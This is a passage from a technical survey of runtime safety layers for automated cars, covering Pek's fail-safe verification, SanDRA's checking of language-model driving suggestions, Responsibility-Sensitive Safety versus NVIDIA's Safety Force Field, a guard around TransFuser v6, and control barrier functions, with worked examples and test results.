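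The planner proposes to hold its speed. The checker has to assume that the leader brakes fully at once and stops after 20²/(2·8) = 25 metres. This gives the ego vehicle 20 + 25 = 45 metres of room. It would travel 10 metres during the proposed half-second, 6 metres before the brakes respond and 25 metres while braking, or 41 metres in total. The proposal passes, and the layer stores the braking manoeuvre.

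The leader now brakes moderately, at 4 m/s². The planner fails to notice and proposes to hold its speed again. The next two cycles turn out as follows:

| Time | Gap | Ego speed | Leader's speed | Proposal | Room needed | Room available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20.0 m | 20.0 m/s | 20 m/s | Hold speed | 41.0 m | 45.0 m | Passes |
| 0.5 s | 19.5 m | 20.0 m/s | 18 m/s | Hold speed | 41.0 m | 39.8 m | Fails |
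| 1.0 s | 18.2 m | 18.4 m/s | 16 m/s | Brake at 4 m/s² | 30.4 m | 34.2 m | Passes |

At 0.5 seconds the proposal is 1.2 metres short, so the ego vehicle starts the stored manoeuvre. It would have stopped 4 metres behind the leader even if the leader had braked fully from the beginning.

By 1.0 seconds the planner has detected the leader's braking and proposes to slow down as well. This proposal passes the check, and the planner regains control after a single cycle. If the planner had proposed holding 18.4 m/s, the car would have needed 35.9 metres, and the layer would have continued braking.

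### Tests with a BMW on a closed track

Pek ran 127 tests over two days in August 2018 with a BMW 7-series on a fenced site near Munich, at up to 15 m/s. The car used its own sensors to detect foam dummies of a vehicle and a pedestrian. The site had no other traffic, so all moving vehicles and pedestrians were simulated.

One of the planners was deliberately bad. It chose random target speeds, steered from side to side and added random errors to the position limits, though every trajectory remained drivable. In one run it accelerated the test car towards the foam car without reacting to it. The layer braked at the last verified moment, and the test car stopped directly in front of the foam car. In another run the test car was travelling at about 13 m/s, and the layer steered it sharply into the next lane instead.

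The layer also handled a simulated car that cut in and braked hard, and simulated pedestrians who stepped into the road. In one of these runs, lateral acceleration reached 4.8 m/s², the highest in any test. Pek reports that the automated car remained safe throughout.

These tests are good evidence that a real car can follow the fail-safe manoeuvres, even near its limits and in heavy rain. They are weaker evidence for the prediction, because Pek chose how the simulated road users moved. For example, the pedestrians entered the lane at the last moment when the car could still react, so that the layer would make it swerve.

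### Recorded traffic in Munich

To test the layer in busier situations, Pek recorded traffic in and around Munich and later applied it to the recordings. The three scenes were a left turn across oncoming traffic, a lane change in dense traffic, and a pedestrian who walked into the road while looking at his phone. Pek tested the left turn and the pedestrian scene with three planners, one of which ignored all other road users.

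The layer prevented collisions with all three. With the planner that ignored everyone, it had to step in more often and braked at up to 6 m/s² before the junction. But the delay was small. The car waited at the junction for less than two seconds, and in the pedestrian scene it averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly faster than the 6.09 m/s with the careful planner. As with nuPlan's replayed traffic, however, these runs don't show what a driver behind would have done.

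The pedestrian scene also depended on a decision made outside the layer. The standard assumptions rule out pedestrians stepping in front of an approaching car. Pek removed this assumption for the man with the phone before he crossed; otherwise, the proof would have covered only the case in which he stayed off the road. Pek suggests that a separate prediction module could make such decisions.

The learned planner in Pek's work was a reinforcement-learning agent for motorway lane changes. Every 3.5 seconds it chose between staying in its lane, moving left and moving right, after the layer had removed every option whose trajectory left the invariably safe set. Pek evaluated it in ten simulated scenes with 143 decisions each, and reports that the car executed only safe trajectories. The agent chose from only three manoeuvres, so these results give little indication of how often the layer would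 reject the output of a planner that proposes whole trajectories.

### How often the check failed behind a human driver

Pek recorded a human driver on four drives along a 17-kilometre route between Munich and Unterschleißheim to find out how often the layer would intervene in ordinary traffic. Instead of a planner's trajectory, the layer checked the one the car would follow if the driver held the current controls for six seconds. The drive with the most failures took 21 minutes, and 101 of its 6,157 checks (1.6%) failed.

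Pek went through the 101 failures by hand and judged 47 justified and 54 unnecessary:

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The driver followed too closely | 26 | Justified |
| Large uncertainty in the sensor data | 18 | Justified |
| A pedestrian stepped into the road | 3 | Justified |
| The prediction lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unnecessary |
| The optimization solver failed | 14 | Unnecessary |
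| Another car left the mapped road | 7 | Unnecessary |

The 18 cases of sensor uncertainty could also be counted as unnecessary, which would bring the unnecessary failures to 72 of 101. Braking was justified by the information available to the layer, but a passenger would have felt the car brake for no visible reason.

In the longest of the 54 cases, a car ahead turned into a parking area that was missing from the map. The layer could no longer determine where that car was allowed to go, so the area it predicted the car might occupy spread over the road. The stored manoeuvre would have slowed the ego vehicle noticeably, from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds.

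Pek reports no false negatives, meaning the layer never passed a dangerous situation as safe. This follows from the definition, because any situation that met the layer's own specification counted as safe.

On these drives, the prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average and the search for a manoeuvre 16.1. The total of about 36 milliseconds fits into the 50 available to a planner that updates 20 times a second, a rate Pek says earlier methods could not reach. But the slowest case must also meet the deadline, and more road users mean more computation. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, address this by starting with a coarse, cautious prediction and refining it for as long as time allows. If time runs out early, the result is still sound, but the trajectory is more likely to be rejected.

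### How braking strength affects rejections

A builder has to decide how hard the fail-safe manoeuvre may brake. Gentle braking is more comfortable when it happens, but it makes the check fail more often because the car takes longer to stop. The prediction then has to reach further ahead, and the areas that other road users could occupy grow quickly.

In *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018) chose a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² for the ego vehicle as a compromise. From their target speed of 9 m/s, it then stops in 2.25 seconds, and they predict other vehicles' motion over the same period. They allow those vehicles accelerations of up to 10 m/s², so in 2.25 seconds a vehicle could end up 25 metres from where it would be at constant speed. If the ego vehicle braked at 8 m/s², the prediction would only need to cover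 1.1 seconds and the deviation would shrink to 6 metres. At 2 m/s², it would need to cover 4.5 seconds and the deviation would grow to about 100 metres. Lane rules and speed limits reduce these deviations, but they still grow as the ego vehicle's braking gets weaker.

They focused mainly on road users hidden from the sensors. They place an imaginary vehicle at each edge of the visible area from which someone with right of way could emerge. Its speed can be anything from zero to 10% above the limit. In one simulation, a container hid the main road until the car was 2 metres from joining it. Without the imaginary vehicle, the car approached at full speed and braked too late to rule out a collision, whereas with it the car slowed down early and stopped in time.

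Even if the main road had been empty, the car would have had to slow to about 2.4 m/s before it could see far enough to continue. In all three of Orzechowski and colleagues' test scenes, the fail-safe manoeuvre started even without another moving vehicle. They attribute this to their simple planner and expect a better planner to slow down earlier by itself.

Pek limits the number of interventions differently, by starting each manoeuvre at the last possible moment. This gives the situation time to resolve itself, but any braking is firmer. To see how this feels, Pek had 31 people use adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, once with the layer and once without, in five dangerous motorway scenes. They felt significantly safer with the layer in four scenes and rated comfort significantly higher in three.

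The comparison was uneven, though, because the version with the layer received information about vehicles that were cutting in, while the version without the layer considered only the car directly ahead. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra information. Every scene was also dangerous, so the study provides little evidence of how passengers would feel about unnecessary braking.

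### Checking manoeuvres proposed by a language model

In *SANDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) apply the same method to a planner that outputs text. Their system gives a large language model a text description of the traffic and asks for three suggestions, ranked from best to worst. Each combines a speed action (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right).

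SanDRA translates each suggestion into a formula in temporal logic. "Accelerate" means the acceleration is always above 0.2 m/s², and "move right" means the car eventually enters the right lane and then stays there. SanDRA then computes a reachable set for the ego vehicle itself, and at each time step it removes the states that would overlap with other road users or break the formula. If no states are left at some step, it rejects the suggestion and tries the next.

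In one urban example, the car approached a junction at 7.7 m/s with the instruction to drive faster. The model's first choice, accelerating into the right lane, failed the check because the vehicle ahead blocked all possible states after 2.4 seconds. The second choice, moving right at constant speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed. When Lin and colleagues added formal traffic rules to the check, slowing down failed too, because the car could no longer keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. SanDRA then switched to a fail-safe trajectory.

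SanDRA over-approximates the ego vehicle's reachable set by using a simplified model that can do more than a real car. An empty set therefore proves that the manoeuvre is impossible, but a non-empty set may contain only states that a real car could not reach. A safety proof still needs a drivable trajectory inside the set and a verified fail-safe manoeuvre. SanDRA's design includes a fail-safe planner that runs in parallel, but the simulator for the closed-loop tests had no emergency manoeuvres, so the tests used a stronger braking command instead.

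Lin and colleagues first tested SanDRA on 800 recorded urban scenes, using OpenAI's GPT-4o without special training. Depending on the type of manoeuvre, the model's first suggestion passed in 74% to 92% of scenes, and at least one of its three suggestions passed in 97% to 99%. After they trained the model on motorway recordings, the first suggestion passed in more than 99%. These checks used the paths that other vehicles actually took, which is much less demanding than covering everything those vehicles could lawfully have done.

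The closed-loop tests compared different predictions on a simulated motorway. The baseline was DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without a formal check. Each version drove 90 runs of six seconds, 30 in each of three traffic settings. The ranges in the table are the averages for the three settings:

| Version | Runs with a collision | Distance in collision-free runs | Time steps using the fallback |
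|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 23 | 95–117 m | none |
| SanDRA, most likely movements | 18 | 94–114 m | about 7% |
| SanDRA, most likely movements and traffic rules | 1 | 68–84 m | 25–26% |
| SanDRA, all lawful movements | 0 | 86–114 m | 4–8% |
| SanDRA, all lawful movements and traffic rules | 0 | 70–86 m | 26–27% |

The choice of prediction accounted for most of the difference in crashes. When SanDRA considered only the most likely movement of each vehicle, it still crashed in a fifth of the runs, and in the lightest traffic it crashed more often than DiLu. When it considered the full set of lawful movements, it never crashed. That is encouraging, but the 90 runs amount to only nine minutes of driving, and the standard car-following model that controlled the other cars is unlikely to produce the worst case.

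With full prediction but without the traffic rules, the car covered 2% to 16% less distance than DiLu, and the loss was greatest on the busy five-lane road. The comparison slightly favours DiLu because its average leaves out the runs in which it crashed. The ride was also rough, as this version obeyed the rule against unnecessary hard braking in only about half of the time steps. When the check included the traffic rules, the car covered over a quarter less distance than DiLu, partly because most runs began with it too close to the car ahead.

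The check took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 111 metres. A smaller model running locally answered in 0.67 seconds. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its speed and the quality of its suggestions are a poor guide to current models, but the time for the check does not depend on the model. Checking all twelve combinations of speed and lane actions without a language model was faster than waiting for GPT-4o's answer. SanDRA can therefore find safe manoeuvres without the language model, which is useful for choosing among them.

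## Using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and Safety Force Field as checkers

In every cycle, Pek's layer predicts where other road users could lawfully be and plans a manoeuvre around them. With a distance rule, engineers do most of that work at the design stage by solving the equations of motion once, for the worst case they are prepared to consider. The checker then only puts the current speeds into a formula and compares the result with the actual gap.

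The best-known distance rule is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presents it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. A careful driver allows for reasonable mistakes by other people but not for everything physically possible, because allowing for everything would make driving in traffic impossible.

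### The gap to the car ahead

RSS derives the gap from one bad sequence of events. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone can reasonably expect. The car behind needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates throughout that time. Only then does it brake, perhaps less hard than the car in front. The gap has to be long enough for both cars to stop without touching:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) − v_f²/(2·b_f)

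Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and brakes by at least b_r afterwards, while the front car brakes by at most b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The table works out the gap for two values of the rear car's braking:

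| Term | Meaning | b_r = 4 m/s² | b_r = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_r·ρ | Distance at the current speed while responding | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| ½·a·ρ² | Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
| (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_r) | Braking distance from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| −v_f²/(2·b_f) | Stopping distance of the front car | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| d_min | Minimum gap | 43.2 m | 23.9 m |

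If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², a car following at the 24 metres allowed by the higher braking value would hit the stopped leader at about 12 m/s. Builders will still be tempted to use that value, because the lower one requires a gap of 43 metres, which is over two seconds at this speed, and other drivers will move into it.

The formula compares only the positions where the cars stop. This is enough if the rear car brakes less hard than the front car (b_r < b_f), because the gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end. If the rear car brakes harder (b_r > b_f), the cars could touch before both have stopped, and comparing their final positions would not reveal the collision.

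When the rule is used as a checker, the learned planner may command any acceleration up to a while the gap is at least d_min. Once the gap falls below d_min, the same limit applies for another ρ seconds, after which the car must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this the proper response. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalizes the rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with continuous motion, and proves that it prevents collisions along the lane.

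### Cars side by side

RSS treats sideways motion in the same way. Both cars might accelerate towards each other during the response time, and then reduce their sideways speed to zero. A small margin μ must still remain between them, because cars always sway a little in their lanes. For two cars with sideways speeds w₁ and w₂ towards each other, the minimum sideways gap is μ plus the following distance for each car:

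(w + w′)·ρ/2 + w′²/(2·b_lat), where w′ = w + a_lat·ρ

With illustrative values of a_lat = 0.2 m/s², b_lat = 0.8 m/s² and μ = 0.1 metres, two cars that hold their lanes need a lateral gap of 16 centimetres. If one drifts towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.4 metres.

A situation is dangerous only when the gap along the road and the sideways gap are both too short, and the proper response depends on which became too short last. When one car follows another, they already overlap sideways, so danger begins when the gap along the road becomes too short, and the rear car has to brake. When two cars drive side by side, danger begins when one drifts too close to the other. Both must then stop moving towards each other, which in practice means that a driver who is cutting in has to abandon the lane change.

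### Right of way and hidden traffic

Where two routes cross, the car without priority is at a safe distance as long as it could still stop before entering the other car's route. The car with priority may then drive on normally. But priority does not entitle anyone to drive into an obstruction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues phrase this as "right of way is given, not taken". A driver with a green light who has room to stop must brake for a car stuck in the junction or a pedestrian who steps out against a red light. If the pedestrian steps out too close for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

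At a blind corner, RSS assumes a hidden vehicle at a reasonable speed, much as Orzechowski and colleagues do. Without a limit on that speed, the automated car could never join a main road, because a hidden vehicle at any distance could be moving fast enough to hit it.

### What compliance guarantees

The proof is again by induction, this time over pairs of road users. Two cars cannot collide without first being in a dangerous situation, and when that situation begins, they still have enough room for the proper response. If both respond properly, they either return to a safe distance or stop moving towards each other, and the argument repeats from there.

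In RSS, checking the other cars one at a time is sufficient because the proper responses never conflict. Each response limits how fast the ego vehicle may move in some direction, so the ego vehicle obeys the strictest limit. If RSS also required drivers to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, a car between a tailgater and a braking leader would have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

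Under RSS, there are no collisions if everyone complies. Mobileye's more famous claim, that a car that complies never causes a collision, is partly true by definition, because RSS holds a road user responsible for a collision if that road user failed to respond properly. The substantive result is that when two cars collide in full view of each other, at least one of them must have broken a rule. The guarantee is stronger for a single lane, where a car that responds properly will never run into the car ahead, provided that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than b_f.

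### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA published a similar method, Safety Force Field (SFF), in March 2019. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from a safety procedure, a standard way for each road user to come to a stop. For a car, this means braking at least as hard as a set schedule requires while stopping any sideways motion.

Each road user also has a claimed set, which contains every place and time it could occupy while stopping, from the gentlest braking the schedule allows to the hardest that is physically possible. The set extends ahead of the road user and grows with its speed. If two claimed sets overlap, the road users might collide even if both start to brake now.

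NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Interface*, the documentation for the software version, describes how to turn this into a check on a proposed command:

1. The software simulates the safety procedures of the ego vehicle and of all perceived obstacles.
2. It looks for overlaps between the ego vehicle's claimed set and the others.
3. For each overlap, it works out which steering and acceleration commands would reduce the danger at least as well as the safety procedure.
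4. If the proposed command is not among them, the software replaces it with one that is. By default NVIDIA's correction only brakes, though engineers can give steering some weight.

Step 3 uses a number called the safety potential, P, which is zero when two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. Let x₁ and x₂ be the states of the two road users. By the chain rule of calculus, P changes at the rate

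dP/dt = (∂P/∂x₁)·(dx₁/dt) + (∂P/∂x₂)·(dx₂/dt)

Each term depends only on what one of the two road users does. A claimed set never grows while its owner follows the safety procedure, so the procedure always keeps the owner's term at zero or below. If both road users do at least as well as the procedure, P cannot rise above zero and they cannot collide. By the same calculation, a leading car doesn't have to brake for the car behind it, because braking would increase the overlap and anything else the leader does is at least as good.

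In the car-following example, SFF gives a shorter gap than RSS. With braking of 4 m/s², the ego vehicle claims 50 metres of road, and a leader that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. The claimed sets therefore touch at a gap of 25 metres, compared with 43 under RSS. The whole difference comes from the response time, which Nistér and colleagues leave for each manufacturer to add. The two methods also differ in other ways:

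| | RSS | SFF |
|---|---|---|
| Danger begins when | The gaps along and across the road are both too short | Two claimed sets overlap |
| Response time | Part of the distance formula | Added by the manufacturer |
| Right of way | Part of the rules | Left to a separate layer |
| Swerving | Required if it can prevent a collision without breaking the rules towards others | Allowed if it is at least as good as the safety procedure |

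Nistér and colleagues keep right of way separate so that collision avoidance does not depend on reading signs and traffic lights correctly. As a result, a car can block a junction and still satisfy SFF, because standing still is always allowed. A builder who uses SFF needs another component to make the car yield.

### The dispute over originality

Within a week of the SFF announcement, Mobileye accused NVIDIA of copying RSS. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* (2019) matches terms from the two methods, such as "proper response" with "safety procedure", and calls SFF a close replica of RSS under new names. Mobileye said NVIDIA had approached it in 2018 about working together and then withdrawn. It also complained that nobody could evaluate or implement SFF because NVIDIA had left the safety procedure largely unspecified.

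NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, replied the next day at a conference in Tel Aviv that Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, was wrong (Baumer, 2019, *Nvidia and Mobileye Have the Same Goal, Different Approaches, Says Nvidia CEO*). Huang argued that both companies use mathematics to keep a car from causing accidents but that their methods differ, and that safety is too important a field to discourage new ideas.

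As Mobileye argues, RSS and SFF have a common core. Both assume a worst case, require braking just in time, and prove that there are no collisions if everyone complies. For one car following another, they give the same distance if a manufacturer adds the RSS response time to SFF. But SFF's geometry of overlapping claimed sets is a real difference. Mobileye also overstates the similarity when it says that SFF replicates the RSS rule on avoiding accidents, because RSS requires a swerve in some situations where SFF only allows one.

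The complaint about the safety procedure was partly fair, because Nistér and colleagues describe the steering options but give no figures for the braking schedule. The software documentation is more specific about steering and lists three options: hold the current steering angle, go straight, or line up with the road.

Neither company's account shows who had the idea first. Nistér and colleagues' reference list dates their underlying theory paper to 2017, the year Mobileye published RSS, but that doesn't show when the work began. Mobileye said it had obtained intellectual property rights in RSS, and NVIDIA filed a patent application for its method, *Safety procedure analysis for obstacle avoidance in autonomous vehicles* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2019).

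### Choosing the parameters, and IEEE 2846

Critics of RSS can object that its guarantee depends on parameter values that somebody has to choose. If b_f, the assumed maximum braking of the leader, is too low, a leader that brakes harder invalidates the proof. Setting it too high makes the ego vehicle obstruct traffic. If b_f were unlimited, the ego vehicle would have to treat every leader as stationary and keep 68 metres away at 20 m/s.

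Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, and reply that regulators should set the values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another. Regulators could choose different values for automated cars and human drivers, or for dry and icy roads. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a logical analysis of RSS, likewise treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

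The standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) addresses part of the problem by listing, for a set of traffic scenarios, the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a developer's safety model has to consider. It doesn't prescribe RSS, SFF or any other model. According to IEEE's working group, the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that a vehicle is safe overall. A companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding values for the assumptions. A developer who follows IEEE 2846 can therefore show that the safety layer considers the right kinds of behaviour, but still has to justify each value.

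### Swerves and dense traffic

The RSS distance accounts for the leader braking but not swerving. If the leader steers around a stationary vehicle at the last moment, a car following at the RSS distance may be unable to stop in time. At 30 m/s, a car braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, or a gap of 1.5 seconds, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers often keep much less. They therefore assume that the leader keeps a safe distance from whatever is ahead of it. If that assumption is wrong, the following car must brake and, if possible, swerve.

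RSS also requires an evasive manoeuvre when another driver breaks the rules and a collision is otherwise likely, as long as the manoeuvre does not break the rules towards anyone else. This requirement is sensible but adds no guarantee, because the manoeuvre only has to work if the other car roughly continues its present motion, and there may be no room for any evasive manoeuvre. The car can then hit the stationary vehicle although neither of them broke a rule, while the leader, who was at fault, escapes the collision. Pek's safe set handles swerving more rigorously, since it includes states from which the car can provably steer into a free lane. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of RSS, refers to later work on safe swerves.

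NVIDIA raises a different objection, which concerns dense traffic. To join a packed lane, a driver often has to edge in diagonally while still partly alongside the car behind. Nistér and colleagues argue that a rule with separate minimum distances along and across the road forbids this, because the car is too close in both directions. RSS does seem to forbid it. At 2 m/s, with the earlier values and b_r = 4 m/s², it requires a gap of 2.7 metres along the road before the car may move across. SFF lets the car edge in as long as the claimed sets don't overlap, and these sets are short at walking pace.

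Mobileye says it designed RSS to be useful from the start. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to driver assistance, says the model should allow agile driving because an overly defensive car would block traffic. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car without priority may join a main road if approaching traffic still has room to brake. The example covers an ordinary merge, but not a queue in which nobody leaves 2.7 metres. Neither Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues nor Nistér and colleagues report how often their method blocks a merge that would have been safe. Vorbach's poster *Safety Forcefield Verification*, from an internship at NVIDIA, notes that engineers still need to measure SFF's false positives.

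NVIDIA adds that "across the road" has no clear meaning in a car park or where lane markings are missing. RSS has separate rules for such places, based on the paths that each road user could take while braking. These rules resemble SFF more closely than the RSS rules for lanes do.

### Errors in the perceived distances

Both methods are only as reliable as the distances estimated by the perception system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want dangerous sensing errors to occur less than once in a billion hours of driving. Verifying this rate directly would take over a billion hours of test driving.

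"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proposes using three sensing systems based on different technologies and deciding by majority vote whether a situation is dangerous. If each system has probability p per hour of missing a danger and the same probability of reporting a false one, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most 6·c·p² per hour. The factor c is how many times more often two systems fail together than they would if their failures were unrelated. With c = 1 and p = 1 in 100,000, the bound is 0.6 errors per billion hours, and engineers could test each system on hundreds of thousands of hours of driving instead of billions. With c = 1,000, the bound rises to 600 errors per billion hours.

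Nistér and colleagues also propose a majority vote among three perception systems. To handle ordinary measurement errors, they use the least favourable distance and speed within the margin of error. Both methods are reasonable for a car with several independent sensing systems, but they don't help a builder who takes all the distances from one end-to-end network.

### A guard around TransFuser v6

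In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026), put an RSS-style checker around TransFuser v6, a successor to the TransFuser++ network used in *Synergistic Simplex*. They left the network's weights unchanged. The guard receives the network's final command as two numbers, one for throttle or brake and one for steering. Five rules limit these numbers:

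1. **Planned path:** brake for any obstacle that lies within a corridor around the path the network intends to follow.
2. **Speed limit:** reduce the throttle, or brake gently, above the urban limit.
3. **Red light:** stop if the car cannot safely continue through the junction.
4. **Pedestrians:** yield early to anyone on the crossing ahead or about to enter it.
5. **Steering:** allow less steering as the speed rises, so that the tyres keep their grip.

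The red-light rule turns a distance into a limit on the command. The guard calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop before the line, √(2·b·d), where b is the braking deceleration and d the remaining distance. At 20 metres and 4 m/s², this is 12.6 m/s. If the car is going faster, the guard brakes in proportion to the excess. It then executes the permitted command closest to the network's own. Each rule limits only one of the command's two numbers, so the guard can find this command by keeping each number within its strictest limit.

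Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard in CARLA on Fail2Drive, a benchmark of 100 pairs of short routes with rare hazards. The two routes in a pair have the same road and the same kind of hazard, but only one uses objects and layouts familiar from training. The researchers drove every route with three random seeds, giving 300 runs on familiar scenes and 300 on unfamiliar ones.

| | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard |
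|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Harmonic mean of the two | 74.8 | 80.6 | 91.7 | 89.4 |

With the guard, pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes, collisions with fixed parts of the scene from 15.0% to 7.7%, and vehicle collisions from 4.7% to 3.3%. In 300 runs, that would be 9 pedestrian collisions instead of 19. The drop in vehicle collisions, from 14 to 10, could easily be due to chance. In one scene, the network treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it, and the guard braked because the radar had detected something solid.

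The guard also delayed the car. Infractions for driving too slowly rose from 72.3% to 92.0% of routes, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. When the network planned to pass an obstacle through the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car and kept it stopped, because it could only block plans, not propose alternatives. The success rate doesn't reflect much of this delay, since most of the successful runs must have included an infraction for slow driving.

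The guard also lowered the success rate in scenarios familiar to the network, from 99.0% to 94.8% on Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the guard as inactive when the network is right, but this drop shows that it sometimes intervenes when it should not. They report no intervention rate, so it is unclear how often this happens.

Whether the guard helps overall depends on how often a car meets unfamiliar scenes. On the Fail2Drive figures, the guard increases the number of successful routes if more than about 9% of routes are unfamiliar. With the larger loss on Bench2Drive, the threshold is about 28%. Both thresholds count all failures equally, although a timeout is much less serious than a collision.

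The comparison is also weaker because the results without the guard come from Fail2Drive's public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves. They used the same weights and protocol, but running both versions on the same machines would have given better evidence.

### Why the guard is weaker than RSS

The guard's distance formula for a leader moving in the same direction is the same as Pek's formula for braking behind a leader, and it leaves out acceleration during the response time. With the values from the first example and a brake delay of 0.5 seconds, it gives 50 − 25 + 10 = 35 metres, whereas RSS requires 43. If the car accelerated at 3 m/s² during that half-second and the leader braked fully, the car would hit the leader at about 8 m/s. A second condition makes this less likely by blocking the throttle unless the obstacle is clearly pulling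 away. A collision is still possible if a leader pulls away and then brakes suddenly.

The guard requires more distance from oncoming traffic than RSS does. Two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s would need 220 metres under its formula, compared with 136 metres under RSS if both brake at 4 m/s². But the guard has no equivalent of RSS's sideways distance, so it does not react to a car drifting over from the next lane until that car enters the corridor around the planned path.

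The larger weakness is that the guard shares the network's perception. The rules for red lights and pedestrians use the network's detections and its overhead map. Radar gives some independent protection against solid objects, but the guard only considers objects in a corridor around the network's planned path. It narrows that corridor when the network appears to be steering around something, so a badly judged swerve gets a less thorough check. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument holds only if perception reports the hazard correctly.

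A developer could restore the missing acceleration terms with a small change to the formula and get obstacle detections from a separate lidar detector, such as the one in *Perception Simplex*. Both changes would probably make the guard brake more often, and slow driving is already its main drawback.

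## Filtering commands with control barrier functions and predictive filters

RSS lets the planner accelerate until the gap reaches its minimum, then requires the car to brake. A control barrier function tightens the limit gradually as the car approaches the edge of the safe set. The resulting filter corrects acceleration and steering commands directly, so it also suits learned planners that output commands instead of trajectories.

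### The barrier condition and the quadratic program

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state x, and the car has to stay in the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. The car moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)·u. Here u is the command, f(x) is the motion that happens whatever the command, and g(x) describes the effect of the command. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)·u

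The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the set, the car can execute at least one command that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γ·h(x)

for a fixed positive rate γ. If the car always executes such a command, h can fall no faster than h(0)·e^(−γt), which approaches zero but never becomes negative. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, prove this for a more general condition, in which any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero can replace γ·h. Earlier versions did not let h decrease at all. Under such a rule, a car 100 metres behind another could never close up to 90.

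At each control step, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the planner's command u_p:

minimize ‖u − u_p‖² subject to ∇h·f + ∇h·g·u ≥ −γ·h and u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max

If u_p already meets the constraints, the filter leaves it unchanged. The objective is quadratic and the constraints are linear in u, so this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve very quickly. Ames and colleagues report that controllers of this form have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on scale-model cars.

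### Car following with a 1.8-second headway

Suppose the ego vehicle must stay 5 metres plus 1.8 seconds of travel behind the car ahead:

h = gap − 5 m − 1.8 s × speed

The 1.8 seconds come from a rule of thumb that the distance in metres should be at least half the speed in km/h. Ames and colleagues use the same function without the 5 metres.

At a gap of 40 metres and a speed of 18 m/s, h is 40 − 5 − 32.4 = 2.6 metres. If the leader drives at 14 m/s, the gap shrinks by 4 metres per second, and every 1 m/s² of acceleration lowers h by a further 1.8 metres per second. The barrier condition for the acceleration a is therefore −4 − 1.8·a ≥ −2.6·γ, or

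a ≤ (2.6·γ − 4)/1.8

| Rate γ | Largest share of h the car may lose in one second | Highest acceleration allowed now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per second | 39% | −1.5 m/s² |
| 1 per second | 63% | −0.78 m/s² |
| 2 per second | 86% | +0.67 m/s² |

If the planner outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s², a filter with the lowest rate makes the car brake, while a filter with the highest rate only reduces the acceleration.

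A low rate γ makes the filter brake earlier and more gently. The stop is more comfortable, but the filter overrides the planner in many situations that are still harmless. Suppose the planner keeps proposing to drive at 18 m/s towards a stationary car that the sensors detected from far away. With γ = 0.5, the filter starts to brake at a gap of 73 metres and the deceleration peaks at 3.5 m/s². With γ = 2, it starts to brake at 46 metres and the deceleration peaks at 6.1 m/s².

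### Why a barrier has to respect the brakes

The same function fails when a stopped car appears suddenly, for instance because the leader swerves around it. At 18 m/s, the boundary h = 0 lies at a gap of 37.4 metres. The condition there is −18 − 1.8·a ≥ 0, which requires braking at 10 m/s² or more. If the car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the quadratic program has no solution.

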